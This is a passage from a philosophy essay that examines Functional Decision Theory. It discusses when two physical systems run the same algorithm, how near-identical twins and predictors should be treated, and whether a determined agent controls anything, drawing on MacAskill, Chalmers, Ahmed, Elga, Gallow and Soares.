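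A defender could reply that the agent should treat her function's output only as evidence about other algorithms, and a lesion is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a variant in which the lesion is harmless by itself, but an algorithm checks whether the agent has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her function's output is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so she again refrains from smoking. To avoid this, defenders have to say that the program in the twin's room computes the agent's function but the program that checks for lesions does not.

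## When two physical systems run the same algorithm

Defenders of FDT have to say that only the twin's machine computes the agent's function if they want to treat a twin differently from a program that checks for lesions. Critics and defenders can agree about every circuit in both machines and still disagree about which function each one computes. If no fact settles that question, then what FDT recommends is also unsettled.

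People use "the same algorithm" to mean several things. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while quicksort splits the list around one of its items and then sorts each part. Their steps differ, so they are different algorithms, but they return the same sorted list for every input and so compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares require only a shared function, which is why their two calculators can differ in design. Even this requirement is strict, because a mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and two programs whose outputs differ for even one input in a billion compute different functions. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An agent might therefore be unable to find out whether another system computes the same function as she does,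 even if there is a fact about it.

### A calculator that flips every sign

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If you enter 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the machine gives the negative of the sum, and the two calculators compute different functions. But if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation.

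We can't tell which reading is right by examining the machine, because its circuits are the same under both. Its users' conventions might settle the question, but no conventions fix the meaning of the signals in a brain. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice about how to interpret the predictor's symbols. FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and two under another.

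The same ambiguity exists in ordinary computers. Some circuits output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. Such a circuit computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true". If a low voltage stands for "true" instead, the circuit computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is.

MacAskill's other example concerns systems unrelated to the agent. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states with the algorithm's states so that both go through corresponding sequences. There are many ways of matching them, so one system may run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's decision algorithm, then whenever she imagined her algorithm having a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too. She might then cooperate with her twin to avoid a recession.

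### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers of mind have debated a more extreme version of this problem for decades. In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its states over four successive seconds, r1, r2, r3 and r4, are all different. If "r1 or r3" counts as A and "r2 or r4" counts as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does.

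John Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems rather than discover it in them. This would be a severe problem for FDT, because an agent who supposed that her function yielded "defect" would have to suppose a change in every rock and wall around her.

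David Chalmers replied that a system runs an algorithm only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received other inputs. A broken calculator that permanently shows 7336 gives the right answer for 6288 + 1048, but it would also show 7336 for 2 + 2, so it isn't adding. Putnam's labels likewise cover only the states the rock actually went through.

Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still pass this test for simple programs. He therefore also required that when a program's state has several parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. On his account, a system can run more than one program, but not every program.

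His conditions remove most of the worry about the economy. The economy would have to respond as the agent's function does even to inputs it never received, so a match over one stretch of history is not enough. If some process did all this, a defender could accept it as an instance of the agent's function, like the alien calculator.

The foreign calculator is a harder case because both readings of it meet Chalmers's conditions. Whatever sum you enter, the machine gives the right answer in one notation and the negative of the right answer in the other. So Chalmers can explain why a rock isn't an adding machine, but he can't say whether the foreign calculator is one.

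### Predictors who know very little

Many predictors don't compute anything like the agent's function. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. He imagines another who paints the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave a green box behind. FDT seems to treat these predictors' success as mere correlation, and so to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If he is right, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

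Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could simply accept that FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor goes by nationality. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. But two-boxing looks quite sensible in this case. If the predictor filled the opaque box only because the agent has a Scottish passport, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. An English agent who takes only the opaque box gets nothing, because the predictor left it empty. Accepting the verdict is less of a problem for FDT than MacAskill suggests, although it means that FDT departs from CDT in fewer real situations than its defenders might have hoped.

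MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between lesions and predictors. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, tends both to make people one-box and to put money in their opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason it recommends smoking. Now add an onlooker who examines the lesion and fills the box if she sees that it will make the agent one-box. FDT presumably now recommends one-boxing, though the only change is that the lesion affects the box's contents through a person.

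We can also imagine onlookers who only partly understand what they are doing, or a lesion that gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. Somewhere in such a series, a tiny physical change has to switch the recommended choice from two-boxing to one-boxing. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

Defenders of FDT can reply that an onlooker makes a difference only if she works out the choice by going through something like the agent's own reasoning, not just because she is a person. If she only knows that people with the lesion usually one-box, she makes no more difference than someone who predicts from passports. But she can go through the agent's reasoning more or less thoroughly, so the gradual series remains.

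A common reply is that every theory that maximises expected utility has such jumps. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's recommendations can also flip as an agent becomes more confident that one thing causes another. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT, argues more generally that critics would never scrutinise any other way of making decisions this closely.

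The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Let s be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on her function. Taking one box gives her an expected gain of s × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. The two options are therefore equally good when s is one in a thousand, and she switches to one box when s is higher.

This works if there is a sharp line between predictors and non-predictors and the agent is only unsure where it falls. If being a predictor is a matter of degree, a halfway case doesn't involve uncertainty about a fact. An arrow in FDT's graph can represent a weak influence, but someone has to specify how weak. The obvious source for that number is the observed correlation, which FDT is supposed to ignore in the lesion case.

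### Twins who are not quite identical

Near-copies raise the same difficulty in the twin case. Soares and Levinstein write that the agent's twin would defect if she did because the twin runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". They concede that a full account of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, and leave it to future work. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a calculator struck by a cosmic ray doesn't provide that notion, because the calculator fails to compute its usual function, whereas a near-copy correctly computes a slightly different function.

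*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum essay, argues that two realistic agents who follow FDT would therefore defect against each other:

1. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can only approximate what the ideal version of their theory requires. They might estimate expected utilities from random samples, for example, or plan with rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will almost certainly approximate the theory in different ways. They then compute different functions, and the graph needs a separate function node for each.
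3. Both nodes depend on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other.
4. When an agent intervenes on her own node, the other agent's act stays the same, so she does better by defecting.

Suppose, for example, that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that, as far as each agent knows, the theory is equally likely to recommend either move. The two agents then make the same move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If an agent intervenes on her own function, the probability that the other cooperates stays at one half, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000. If she instead conditions that probability on her own function's output, cooperating is worth $820,000 and defecting $181,000. The essay recommends using such conditional probabilities, which makes FDT a form of evidential theory.

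The agents might happen to use the same approximation. The essay dismisses this possibility because there are many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection. But how likely an exact match must be to make cooperating worthwhile depends on the prizes. With prizes of a million and a thousand, an agent can expect to do better by cooperating if she thinks the probability of an exact match is above one in a thousand. In Hofstadter's game, where defecting is more tempting, the probability would have to exceed a threshold between a third and a half, depending on how likely an unmatched player is to cooperate.

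Another objection is that two agents who approximate their theory in hard cases may still follow it exactly in easy ones, such as a simple prisoner's dilemma. The essay replies that they would have to divide the easy cases from the hard ones in the same way, because it treats a function node as a table of what to do in every situation, and one different entry makes a different node. This requirement seems too strict. In Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the agent intervenes on her function's output for her present input. If both agents correctly work out what the ideal theory recommends in this one game, it shouldn't matter that they would differ in others. But this won't help with complicated choices, where real agents have to approximate.

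The essay also considers agents who try to get around the problem by reasoning as if they were the ideal theory, since they know that the other agent's act depends on that theory. According to the essay, this fails when both agents try it. Each expects her opponent to cooperate because he imagines himself to be the ideal theory, so both defect.

The argument is weaker against Newcomb's predictor. If she only tries to work out what the ideal theory recommends, she computes a function of her own. But if she models this particular agent, including its shortcuts, her prediction depends on the agent's function. The essay accepts that FDT has a good argument for taking one box in that case. It also admits that conditional probabilities don't guarantee cooperation. If two developers build their systems on different principles and let them improve independently, the systems' choices may hardly correlate.

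A long record of matching doesn't settle whether two agents share a function either. Suppose someone has been psychologically identical to the agent up to the moment of choice, and then defects. If the agent also defects, they seem to have run the same function, so FDT implies that she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they ran different functions, so she should have defected. This happens because a function includes all of its outputs, so whether two agents share one depends partly on the choice they are about to make. A defender of FDT can answer that the agent should go by how they are both built, since deterministic systems with the same construction and the same input can't choose differently.

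### Mappings as matters of opinion

Some defenders accept that there is no objective fact about which systems share a function. Many Bayesians think that probabilities describe an agent's beliefs and not the world, but they don't conclude that expected utility theory is empty. Perhaps an agent can similarly supply her own view of which systems share her function. In a comment on *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a reader takes this view of near-copies and treats function nodes as practical constructions, which may differ between agents who care about different things. If so, an agent doesn't have to give her near-twin a separate node.

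Subjective probabilities have to fit experience, though. Someone who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time will keep losing bets until she changes her mind. But if two agents agree about every correlation in the world, and only one draws an arrow from her function to the lesion, no observation will show that either is mistaken. If an agent has to choose the arrows that predict best, she must draw one to the lesion as well as to her twin. If she doesn't have to, the difference between a twin and a lesion is whatever she takes it to be.

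A defender who wants an objective fact about which algorithm a system runs can point out that other theories need one too. On a popular view of the mind, for example, whether an animal suffers depends on which computations its brain performs. People who hold this view have a reason to think MacAskill's argument goes wrong somewhere, but this reason doesn't identify the mistake.

### What one output reveals about another

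Under another proposal, two systems run the same algorithm for a given agent if learning the output of one helps her infer the output of the other. Someone who sees 7336 on an ordinary calculator can infer that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever its makers mean by the minus sign, so she doesn't need to choose between MacAskill's two readings. The first display adds little here because she could easily do the sum herself. But an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her own output, so she can learn something new about her twin by supposing a particular output.

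The inference can be a proof instead of an appeal to past frequencies. Suppose that the agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one, and that the twin's programming language differs from hers only in swapping capital and small letters. She can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that my program cooperates in my situation.
2. If I exchange "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its calculation, every step is still valid, because the colours play no part in the reasoning. So the program also cooperates when it is in a blue room and its twin is in a red one.
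3. Translating a program from my language into my twin's never changes what it does.
4. So my twin cooperates.

The proof about the twin may not clearly separate logical dependence from correlation. It works only if the agent knows which program the other machine contains, and she has to learn that by observation. No such proof leads from her program's output alone to whether she has a lesion, but she might also learn by observation that everybody who smokes has the lesion. She could then deduce from "my program yields 'smoke'" that she has it.

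Both deductions combine a supposition about the agent's output with something she has observed. To allow the deduction about twins and exclude the one about lesions, defenders have to restrict which observations she may use, perhaps to facts about how a system is built. That restriction is reasonable, but defenders still have to justify it, because it is what separates the two cases. The proposal also doesn't help much with near-copies, because an agent usually can't prove what a different approximation of her theory will yield.

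### Using whatever mapping works

A more pragmatic version of FDT uses isomorphisms instead of a general theory of sameness. Two functions f and g are isomorphic if there are reversible relabellings, a of their inputs and b of their outputs, such that b(f(x)) = g(a(x)) for every input x. For MacAskill's calculators, a leaves the inputs unchanged and b flips the sign. The relabelling may cover only part of what each system does. For example, thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry, but they both switch the heating on when a room gets too cold. The twins only need to know about each other that they will both cooperate or both defect.

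An agent who follows this version first works out which act CDT recommends and that act's expected value. She then uses ordinary methods to look for isomorphisms that probably hold between her own decisions and other processes, such as comparing code, testing two programs on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. If acting on an isomorphism has a higher expected value than CDT's act, after allowing for the chance that the isomorphism is false, she acts on it. Otherwise she follows CDT. She can ignore the US economy because nobody has found a mapping between it and her brain that she could use.

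The agent's choice changes more than once across MacAskill's series of predictors. She takes both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, and one box if it simulates her accurately. She takes both boxes again if she can tell that she is the real person and not the simulation. These changes seem less arbitrary than MacAskill's objection suggests, because each follows a change in what she can gain from being predictable.

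Randomised trials can separate some cases of dependence from mere correlation. If experimenters randomly assign people decision rules before the prediction, a predictor who relies on nationality will start to make mistakes, while one who simulates their reasoning will not. This test works because the assigned rule physically influences the simulation. It fails for twins, because giving one twin a new rule does not affect the other. The agent has to compare the twins' code instead, which again raises the question of what the code must have in common.

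The comparison with CDT can also go wrong. Suppose the agent is certain that her twin is an exact copy and begins 99.95% confident that the twin will cooperate. CDT then values defecting at $1,000,500. Cooperating can bring her at most $1,000,000, so she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. The rule had her compare cooperating with a payoff she could get only if she and her twin chose differently, which she knew they wouldn't.

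### Building a shared procedure

Agents could also avoid comparing their complete algorithms by constructing a smaller, shared one from what they know about each other. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Two near-copies might have common knowledge that they both understand the payoff table, both want money, and are in similar positions. A procedure that uses only these facts gives a single recommendation. Each agent can work through the procedure and let it influence her choice, much as two people in a dispute might defer to an arbitrator.

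This works well for near-copies, which can share the procedure despite many differences. It also excludes lesions, which have no knowledge to share. But each agent must still decide whether to follow the recommendation. A causal decision theorist will say that, whatever the other does, the agent gains $1,000 by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate. A defender could reply that the other agent would then ignore it too, but this assumes that the agents' decisions about whether to follow the procedure depend on each other. The procedure can't establish that by itself, because the agents are deciding whether to use it.

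### Which correlations survive a change of code

Subjunctive dependence can also be defined from the point of view of a programmer choosing an agent's code. A prediction then depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that the programmer couldn't break by choosing different code. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take two, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The programmer can break this correlation by writing an agent that takes both boxes whatever its eye colour, so the prediction doesn't depend on the agent in this sense.

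A predictor might base its prediction on watching the agent play earlier games, without ever computing the agent's function. Different code would have led to different choices in those games, and so to a different prediction. The definition therefore counts this as dependence. Supporters of the definition think Yudkowsky and Soares's version leaves such cases out.

Critics reply that the original version already covers them. For example, a predictor might have watched 100 games and predict one-boxing if the agent took one box in more than half of them. The agent's function produced all of those choices, so the function node has an arrow to each choice, and each choice has an arrow to the prediction. An agent who understood this could exploit the predictor by taking one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. The opaque box would stay full, and she would make an average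 of just under $1,000,500 per game.

However, the exploit counts against this reply. A deterministic agent can take one box in some games and two in others only if she responds to some difference between the games, such as her memory of how often she has one-boxed so far. Her function then receives a different input in each game, so her 100 choices don't all come from a single output. But her earlier choices cause the prediction in the ordinary way, and an agent who follows CDT and plans ahead could also exploit the predictor.

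Defining dependence in terms of code distinguishes it from correlation and makes it testable, because a programmer can change the code and see what else changes. But the test detects only ordinary causation, meaning the code's effects on whatever examines it or is copied from it. Changing the program on the agent's machine doesn't change her twin's, so under this definition the twin's act doesn't depend on the agent's. Changing both would require editing a source file they share, and an alien twin doesn't share one with her.

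## Whether a determined agent controls anything

An agent can't give herself different code, though a programmer can. If she is a deterministic program, her code and input fix her act before she begins to deliberate. Critics of FDT ask how she could control a function's output when only one output was ever possible. Defenders answer that the same objection would apply to her control over her own hand, since it could only ever have moved one way.

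### Both theories imagine things that won't happen

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this answer into an argument from parity. An agent who follows CDT compares what would happen if she pressed "cooperate" with what would happen if she pressed "defect". If she is deterministic, only one of these will occur. Causal decision theorists still say that agents do well if they imagine acting in several ways and take the act with the best imagined result. An agent who follows FDT does the same with the possible outputs of her function. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the claim that the FDT agent controls her function would also show that a deterministic CDT agent doesn't control her own act. If so, neither side can use control as an argument against the other.

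They also argue that the scenarios CDT agents imagine are the stranger ones. Suppose Newcomb's predictor never makes mistakes. A CDT agent takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. Asked what would have happened had she taken one box, she says she would have left with nothing. In that scenario the infallible predictor has made a mistake, so she is reasoning as though it could foresee everything she does except her final decision.

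Critics complain that FDT posits a non-physical link between minds, but a similar charge can be made against CDT. The CDT agent believes that her choice has causes, like everything else in the world, but when she weighs her options she treats it as if it came from outside the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather treat decision-making as "a natural phenomenon like any other".

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT and more or less accepts this description. He assumes that a rational agent should consider what would happen if her choice did not depend on its causal past. This is a rule for imagining alternatives, and someone can follow it without believing that choices have no causes. But an agent can also follow FDT without believing that her function could have given another output. Neither theory requires false beliefs about physics, so the dispute is about which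 way of imagining alternatives gives better advice.

### A coin for a dollar

Yudkowsky and Soares test CDT on Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper popularized. In their version, the agent can only stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. An agent who follows FDT stays and saves the $1,000, since Death will find her in either city.

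An agent who follows CDT has trouble making up her mind. If she expects to stay, she expects Death to be in Damascus. She then imagines her own location changing while Death's stays the same, and Aleppo looks safe. Once she plans to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safe instead. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius suggest that she should adjust her beliefs until neither city looks better. Let p be her probability that she stays, which is also her probability that Death is in Damascus:

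- Staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000.
- Fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

Staying and traveling have the same expected value, $499,500, when p is 0.5005. She can pick a city with a pseudorandom procedure whose result she can't foresee. But the procedure is deterministic and Death can foresee its result, so she dies anyway, and about half the time she has also paid for the journey.

Suppose somebody now offers her a truly random coin for $1. Even Death can't predict how it will land, so if she tosses it to choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. Tossing it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. But she already values going to either city at $499,500, so she doesn't buy the coin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500 for this value, apparently a slip.) She refuses it even though she knows she will certainly die without it.

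Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", and it is hard to disagree. An agent who follows EDT would buy the coin too, so the case doesn't favour FDT over EDT. But it shows that CDT's way of imagining alternatives can harm an agent by leading her to act on a chance of survival that she doesn't believe she has.

An anonymous commenter suggests to Soares that a sensible causal decision theorist would notice that she can't escape Death and reason accordingly. Their exchange was published by MIRI, the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky developed FDT. Soares replies that CDT doesn't allow this. Her acts don't cause Death's location, so the theory requires her to evaluate them as if his location were independent of them. If she instead lets the accuracy of Death's predictions constrain the outcomes she imagines, she is already reasoning as FDT recommends.

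Gallow thinks CDT is right that the agent has control over whether she dies. He asks you to imagine watching a friend make the choice when you know where Death is waiting. If Death is in Aleppo and your friend is riding there, turning back would save her life, even if you are sure she won't. He argues that she therefore controls whether she dies, although she has no control over her belief that she will. He does fault CDT because its advice changes with the agent's predictions about her own choice.

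The onlooker is right about which city is safe, but this doesn't help the agent, who doesn't know which one it is. Death has foreseen whatever she decides without the coin. Gallow could answer that this shows only that she won't escape, not that she can't. Even so, she has a better chance of escaping if she uses the coin than if she decides for herself.

### Contingent and mathematical falsehoods

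Schwarz answers the parity argument by denying that causal decision theory has the agent suppose anything impossible. Even if her machine is going to press "cooperate", it could have pressed "defect". On Lewis's account, if it had, the past would have been the same until a small miracle just before the press. Others prefer to imagine a slightly different past and unbroken laws. Neither description is contradictory. By contrast, a function that yields "cooperate" on a given input could not have yielded "defect" on that input.

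Soares replies that a full description of a deterministic universe is inconsistent with every act but one. Both theories therefore have to imagine something inconsistent, and the question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine".

He is right about the full description, but causal decision theorists can delete part of it, such as the state of one circuit on Friday, and the rest is then consistent with "defect". A defender of FDT who supposes that the function yields "defect" can delete only the function's definition or the rules of arithmetic. Without the definition, she is thinking about a different function, and without the arithmetic, she can't work out what follows. The two kinds of falsehood therefore differ for anyone who wants to know what would follow from them.

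The parity argument answers a critic who says that nobody can control a function's output because it was settled all along. In a deterministic world, the agent's press was settled all along too. But another critic may say that it makes no sense to suppose that the function has a different output. This objection is just as principled, and it doesn't apply to CDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares claim too much when they say that every principled objection applies to both theories.

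CDT's advantage also creates a problem for its defenders, who have to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. The answer makes no difference in ordinary decisions, where nobody's payoff depends on a stray voltage or a tiny breach of the laws, but Ahmed invented bets whose payoffs do depend on such things.

### A bet on the distant past

*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet that Billy offers to Suzie, who believes in determinism. It concerns a proposition P about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is true if that state, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. The payoffs are:

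| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie's choice has no effect on what happened ten million years ago, so under CDT she uses the same probability for P, say q, in evaluating both bets:

- Bet 1 is worth q × $10 − (1 − q) × $1, which comes to q × $11 − $1.
- Bet 2 is worth q × $1 − (1 − q) × $10, which comes to q × $11 − $10.

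Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever q is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So CDT recommends a certain loss over a certain win, and Suzie can work this out before she chooses.

Lewis's small miracles explain why a follower of CDT would not regret the loss. Suppose that Suzie takes Bet 1. On Lewis's account, if she had taken Bet 2, the ancient past would have been the same, but a neuron would have misfired just before she chose. P would still have been false, because it depends on what the actual laws imply given that past. She would therefore have lost $10, so she can be glad that she lost only $1. But she could have lost $10 only if something had violated laws that she believes have no exceptions.

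The bet involves no predictor, twin or simulation. Causal decision theorists can't easily say that it rewards irrationality, as they do about Newcomb's problem, because nobody has filled any boxes based on what kind of person Suzie is. Drescher would take Bet 2, since P describes the sort of fact about the past that he claims to have a choice about.

One could object that Suzie isn't free if the past determines her act, so there is nothing she should do. *Causal Decision Theory is false* already answers this by requiring only that she be free enough for CDT to apply to her. If determinism rules out even that, CDT doesn't apply to the twins either, since they are deterministic programs.

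Cian Dorr argues instead that if people in a deterministic world had acted otherwise, the laws would still have held and the past would have been different. If Suzie were to take Bet 2, the ancient past would have been one that leads to Bet 2, so P would be true and she would win. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that a version of CDT based on such counterfactuals gives the recommendations Ahmed wants. However, Suzie's choice then makes a difference to the distant past without causing it. A causal decision theorist who accepts this accepts a form of acausal dependence, though one that doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

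### A bet on the laws

If causal decision theorists instead hold the past fixed and let the laws vary, Ahmed's other bet is a problem for them. Let D be the proposition that some deterministic theory, such as Newton's, is true without exception. An agent is 99% confident of D and cares only about telling the truth. She can raise her hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and obviously she should raise it.

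On Lewis's account, though, if D is true, it would have been false had she acted differently. Suppose that D is true. If she is going to raise her hand, affirming D is correct, but denying it would have been correct too, because the miracle needed to keep her hand down would have made D false. If she is going to keep her hand down, denying D is a mistake, but affirming it would also have been one. The two acts are therefore equally good if D is true, and denying D is better if D is false. So CDT recommends denying D even if she has only the slightest doubt about it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) attributes this result to the standard account of counterfactuals, not to CDT itself.

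In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains why a better account of counterfactuals is hard to find. Causal decision theorists want an agent to hold fixed whatever she can't causally control, including the past and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws together allow her only one act.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that the problem arises for any theory that values an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, using the probabilities the agent assigns when she supposes that she does it. Both EDT and the usual versions of CDT have this form, although they understand "supposes" differently.

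Elga pairs the bet on D with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that the agent now raises her hand. She very much wants H to be true, and she would also get a small bonus for keeping her hand down. She can't affect what happened in 1900, so causal decision theorists say that she should keep her hand down and collect the bonus. They presumably also want her to affirm D in the other bet. Elga shows that she can't consistently do both:

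1. To affirm D, she must think that D is more likely to be true if she raises her hand than it is to be false if she keeps it down.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true as well. So, supposing that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
3. She will keep her hand down for a bonus of any size only if H is at least as probable when she supposes that she keeps it down as when she supposes that she raises it. Otherwise she would give up a small enough bonus to make H more likely.
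4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So, supposing that she keeps it down, "D is false" is at least as probable as H.
5. Together, the last three steps imply that D is at least as likely to be false if she keeps her hand down as it is to be true if she raises it. This contradicts the first step.

Someone who wants to keep CDT must therefore give up one of the two recommendations, or stop evaluating acts in this way. Elga mentions Bales's suggestion that an agent might have some causal influence over the laws if laws are only summaries of what happens. Joyce denies that the usual argument for two-boxing applies to the problem about 1900. If D is true, one of the agent's options is physically impossible, though she doesn't know which, so Joyce thinks she can ignore the cases where D is true.

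Joyce's reply creates a problem for critics of FDT. If a determined agent isn't really making a decision, CDT can't recommend that a program in a sealed room defect. The parity argument would then succeed, since neither theory's agent would control anything.

### Fusco's and Gallow's replies

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) argues that the agent's probabilities may differ between Elga's two problems by the time she acts. Fusco treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor. As the agent starts to carry out a plan, she becomes more confident about what she is doing, and so about what the laws predicted. The prizes affect which plan she starts to carry out.

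In one of Fusco's examples, a woman lives in Hoboken, New Jersey. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the woman to take a free bus there. At first the woman is 75% sure that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw it. Under CDT, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. But if she gets on the bus and becomes 90% sure that she is going, going is worth $13.50 and staying $1. She can therefore end up satisfied with either choice.

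Fusco thinks an agent can likewise start both of Elga's problems with the same probabilities, then become confident that she will raise her hand in one and keep it down in the other. Elga's proof concerns a single set of probabilities, so it doesn't rule this out.

Elga's argument does have this gap, but filling it doesn't seem to rescue CDT in the bet on the laws. Fusco accepts that under CDT, supposing an act doesn't change the probability of anything the agent can't causally influence. The agent can't causally influence the state of the world in 1900, so H has the same probability whichever act she supposes. D is no more probable than H if she raises her hand, and "D is false" is at least as probable as H if she keeps it down. Denying D is therefore at least as good as affirming it, however confident she becomes during her deliberation that she will raise her hand. The woman in Hoboken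 doesn't have this problem, because she can suppose that the predictor made a mistake without supposing that any law has failed.

Fusco also suggests that a determined agent's control might be the ability to choose which of her options she has good reason to believe she is taking, even though she can't choose which of them is physically possible. Fusco doubts that an agent without this ability would face a decision at all.

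Gallow would say that we must not confuse control over our beliefs with control over the world. He imagines two boxes that always contain the same amount. Both contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that she would take the right. An agent who follows EDT would pay up to $90 to take the left box. But a friend who could see into both boxes would think she was wasting her money, since the right box contains just as much.

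The friend's view is less helpful in Suzie's case. A friend who knew the laws of nature and the ancient past would know which bet Suzie would take. If P is false, he could say that Bet 2 would lose her $10, but only by imagining a violation of those laws. With the two boxes, he only has to imagine that the predictor was wrong.

Gallow's more ambitious reply is an account of counterfactuals, given in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022). On this account, even in a deterministic world, it is true that if you had chosen differently, no laws would have been violated. It is also true that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Defenders of CDT would then no longer have to choose between holding the past fixed and holding the laws fixed. Schwarz discusses the account in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without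 miracles and backtracking* and isn't convinced.

If Gallow is right, CDT loses some of its advantage over FDT. In a deterministic world, the laws and initial conditions together determine the choice, so no possible world combines a different choice with both the actual laws and the actual initial conditions. A causal decision theorist who relies on both of Gallow's claims therefore can't say that her alternatives are possible worlds while FDT's are not.

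### Deciding as ruling outcomes out

Soares explains control without supposing that the agent changes anything. He tells the commenter that all decision-making power comes from "the ability to induce contradictions". Consider a program that lists the available acts, predicts the outcome of each, and outputs the act with the best outcome. Given its code and input, it would be contradictory for the program to output a worse act. Soares compares this to tax software, where a programmer writes the code so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the transistors completes a tax return.

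On this account, the bad future was never consistent with the program's presence, because the program compares outcomes. The program therefore doesn't turn a bad future into a good one. This also explains why it can be useful to reason about acts that will never happen, since the program has to evaluate the worse act in order to reject it.

In Soares's cosmic-ray case, an agent who follows EDT gets stuck taking $1 instead of $100. An agent who follows CDT or FDT takes the $100 even if someone tells her that she takes it only when a cosmic ray hits her, so the claim was never true of her. Gallow says much the same about an oracle who predicts that you will take $1 when you could have $100. He argues that knowing what you will do doesn't make it inevitable, and that you should take the $100 and conclude that the prophecy was wrong or that you misremembered it.

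Soares then applies the idea to the termite letter. To find out what the agent would do, the predictor must imagine her receiving the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay, the scenario contradicts the letter, so the predictor can't send it to a house without termites. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". An agent never ends up in a contradictory situation, and some situations never happen to her because her choice would have contradicted them.

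Soares's account seems to give a determined agent control over her own act without any change in the facts. Which futures a program rules out depends on how it ranks outcomes, and this is a reply to the objection that a stone also rules out some futures, such as one in which it floats. We can check this dependence by comparing the program with others that rank outcomes differently, without supposing that the original program does anything other than what it does.

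The account is less helpful with the twins. If their program yields "cooperate", it rules out defection wherever a machine runs it correctly. But defection is ruled out in the other room because the twin's own machine runs the program, and it would be ruled out even if the agent's machine had been switched off. Control in this sense belongs to the program. An agent can say that she controls both presses if she thinks of herself as the program, but as a particular machine she controls only her own. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* makes the stronger claim that you can move another person's arm just by moving your own.

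The commenter raises a harder problem, in which the agent already has the termite letter. If the predictor never makes mistakes, she can't both pay and have termites, so it seems that she can rule out termites by paying. Soares answers that she shouldn't reason from the fact that she has the letter. Agents who would pay have termites just as often as agents who would refuse, and paying only costs her money.

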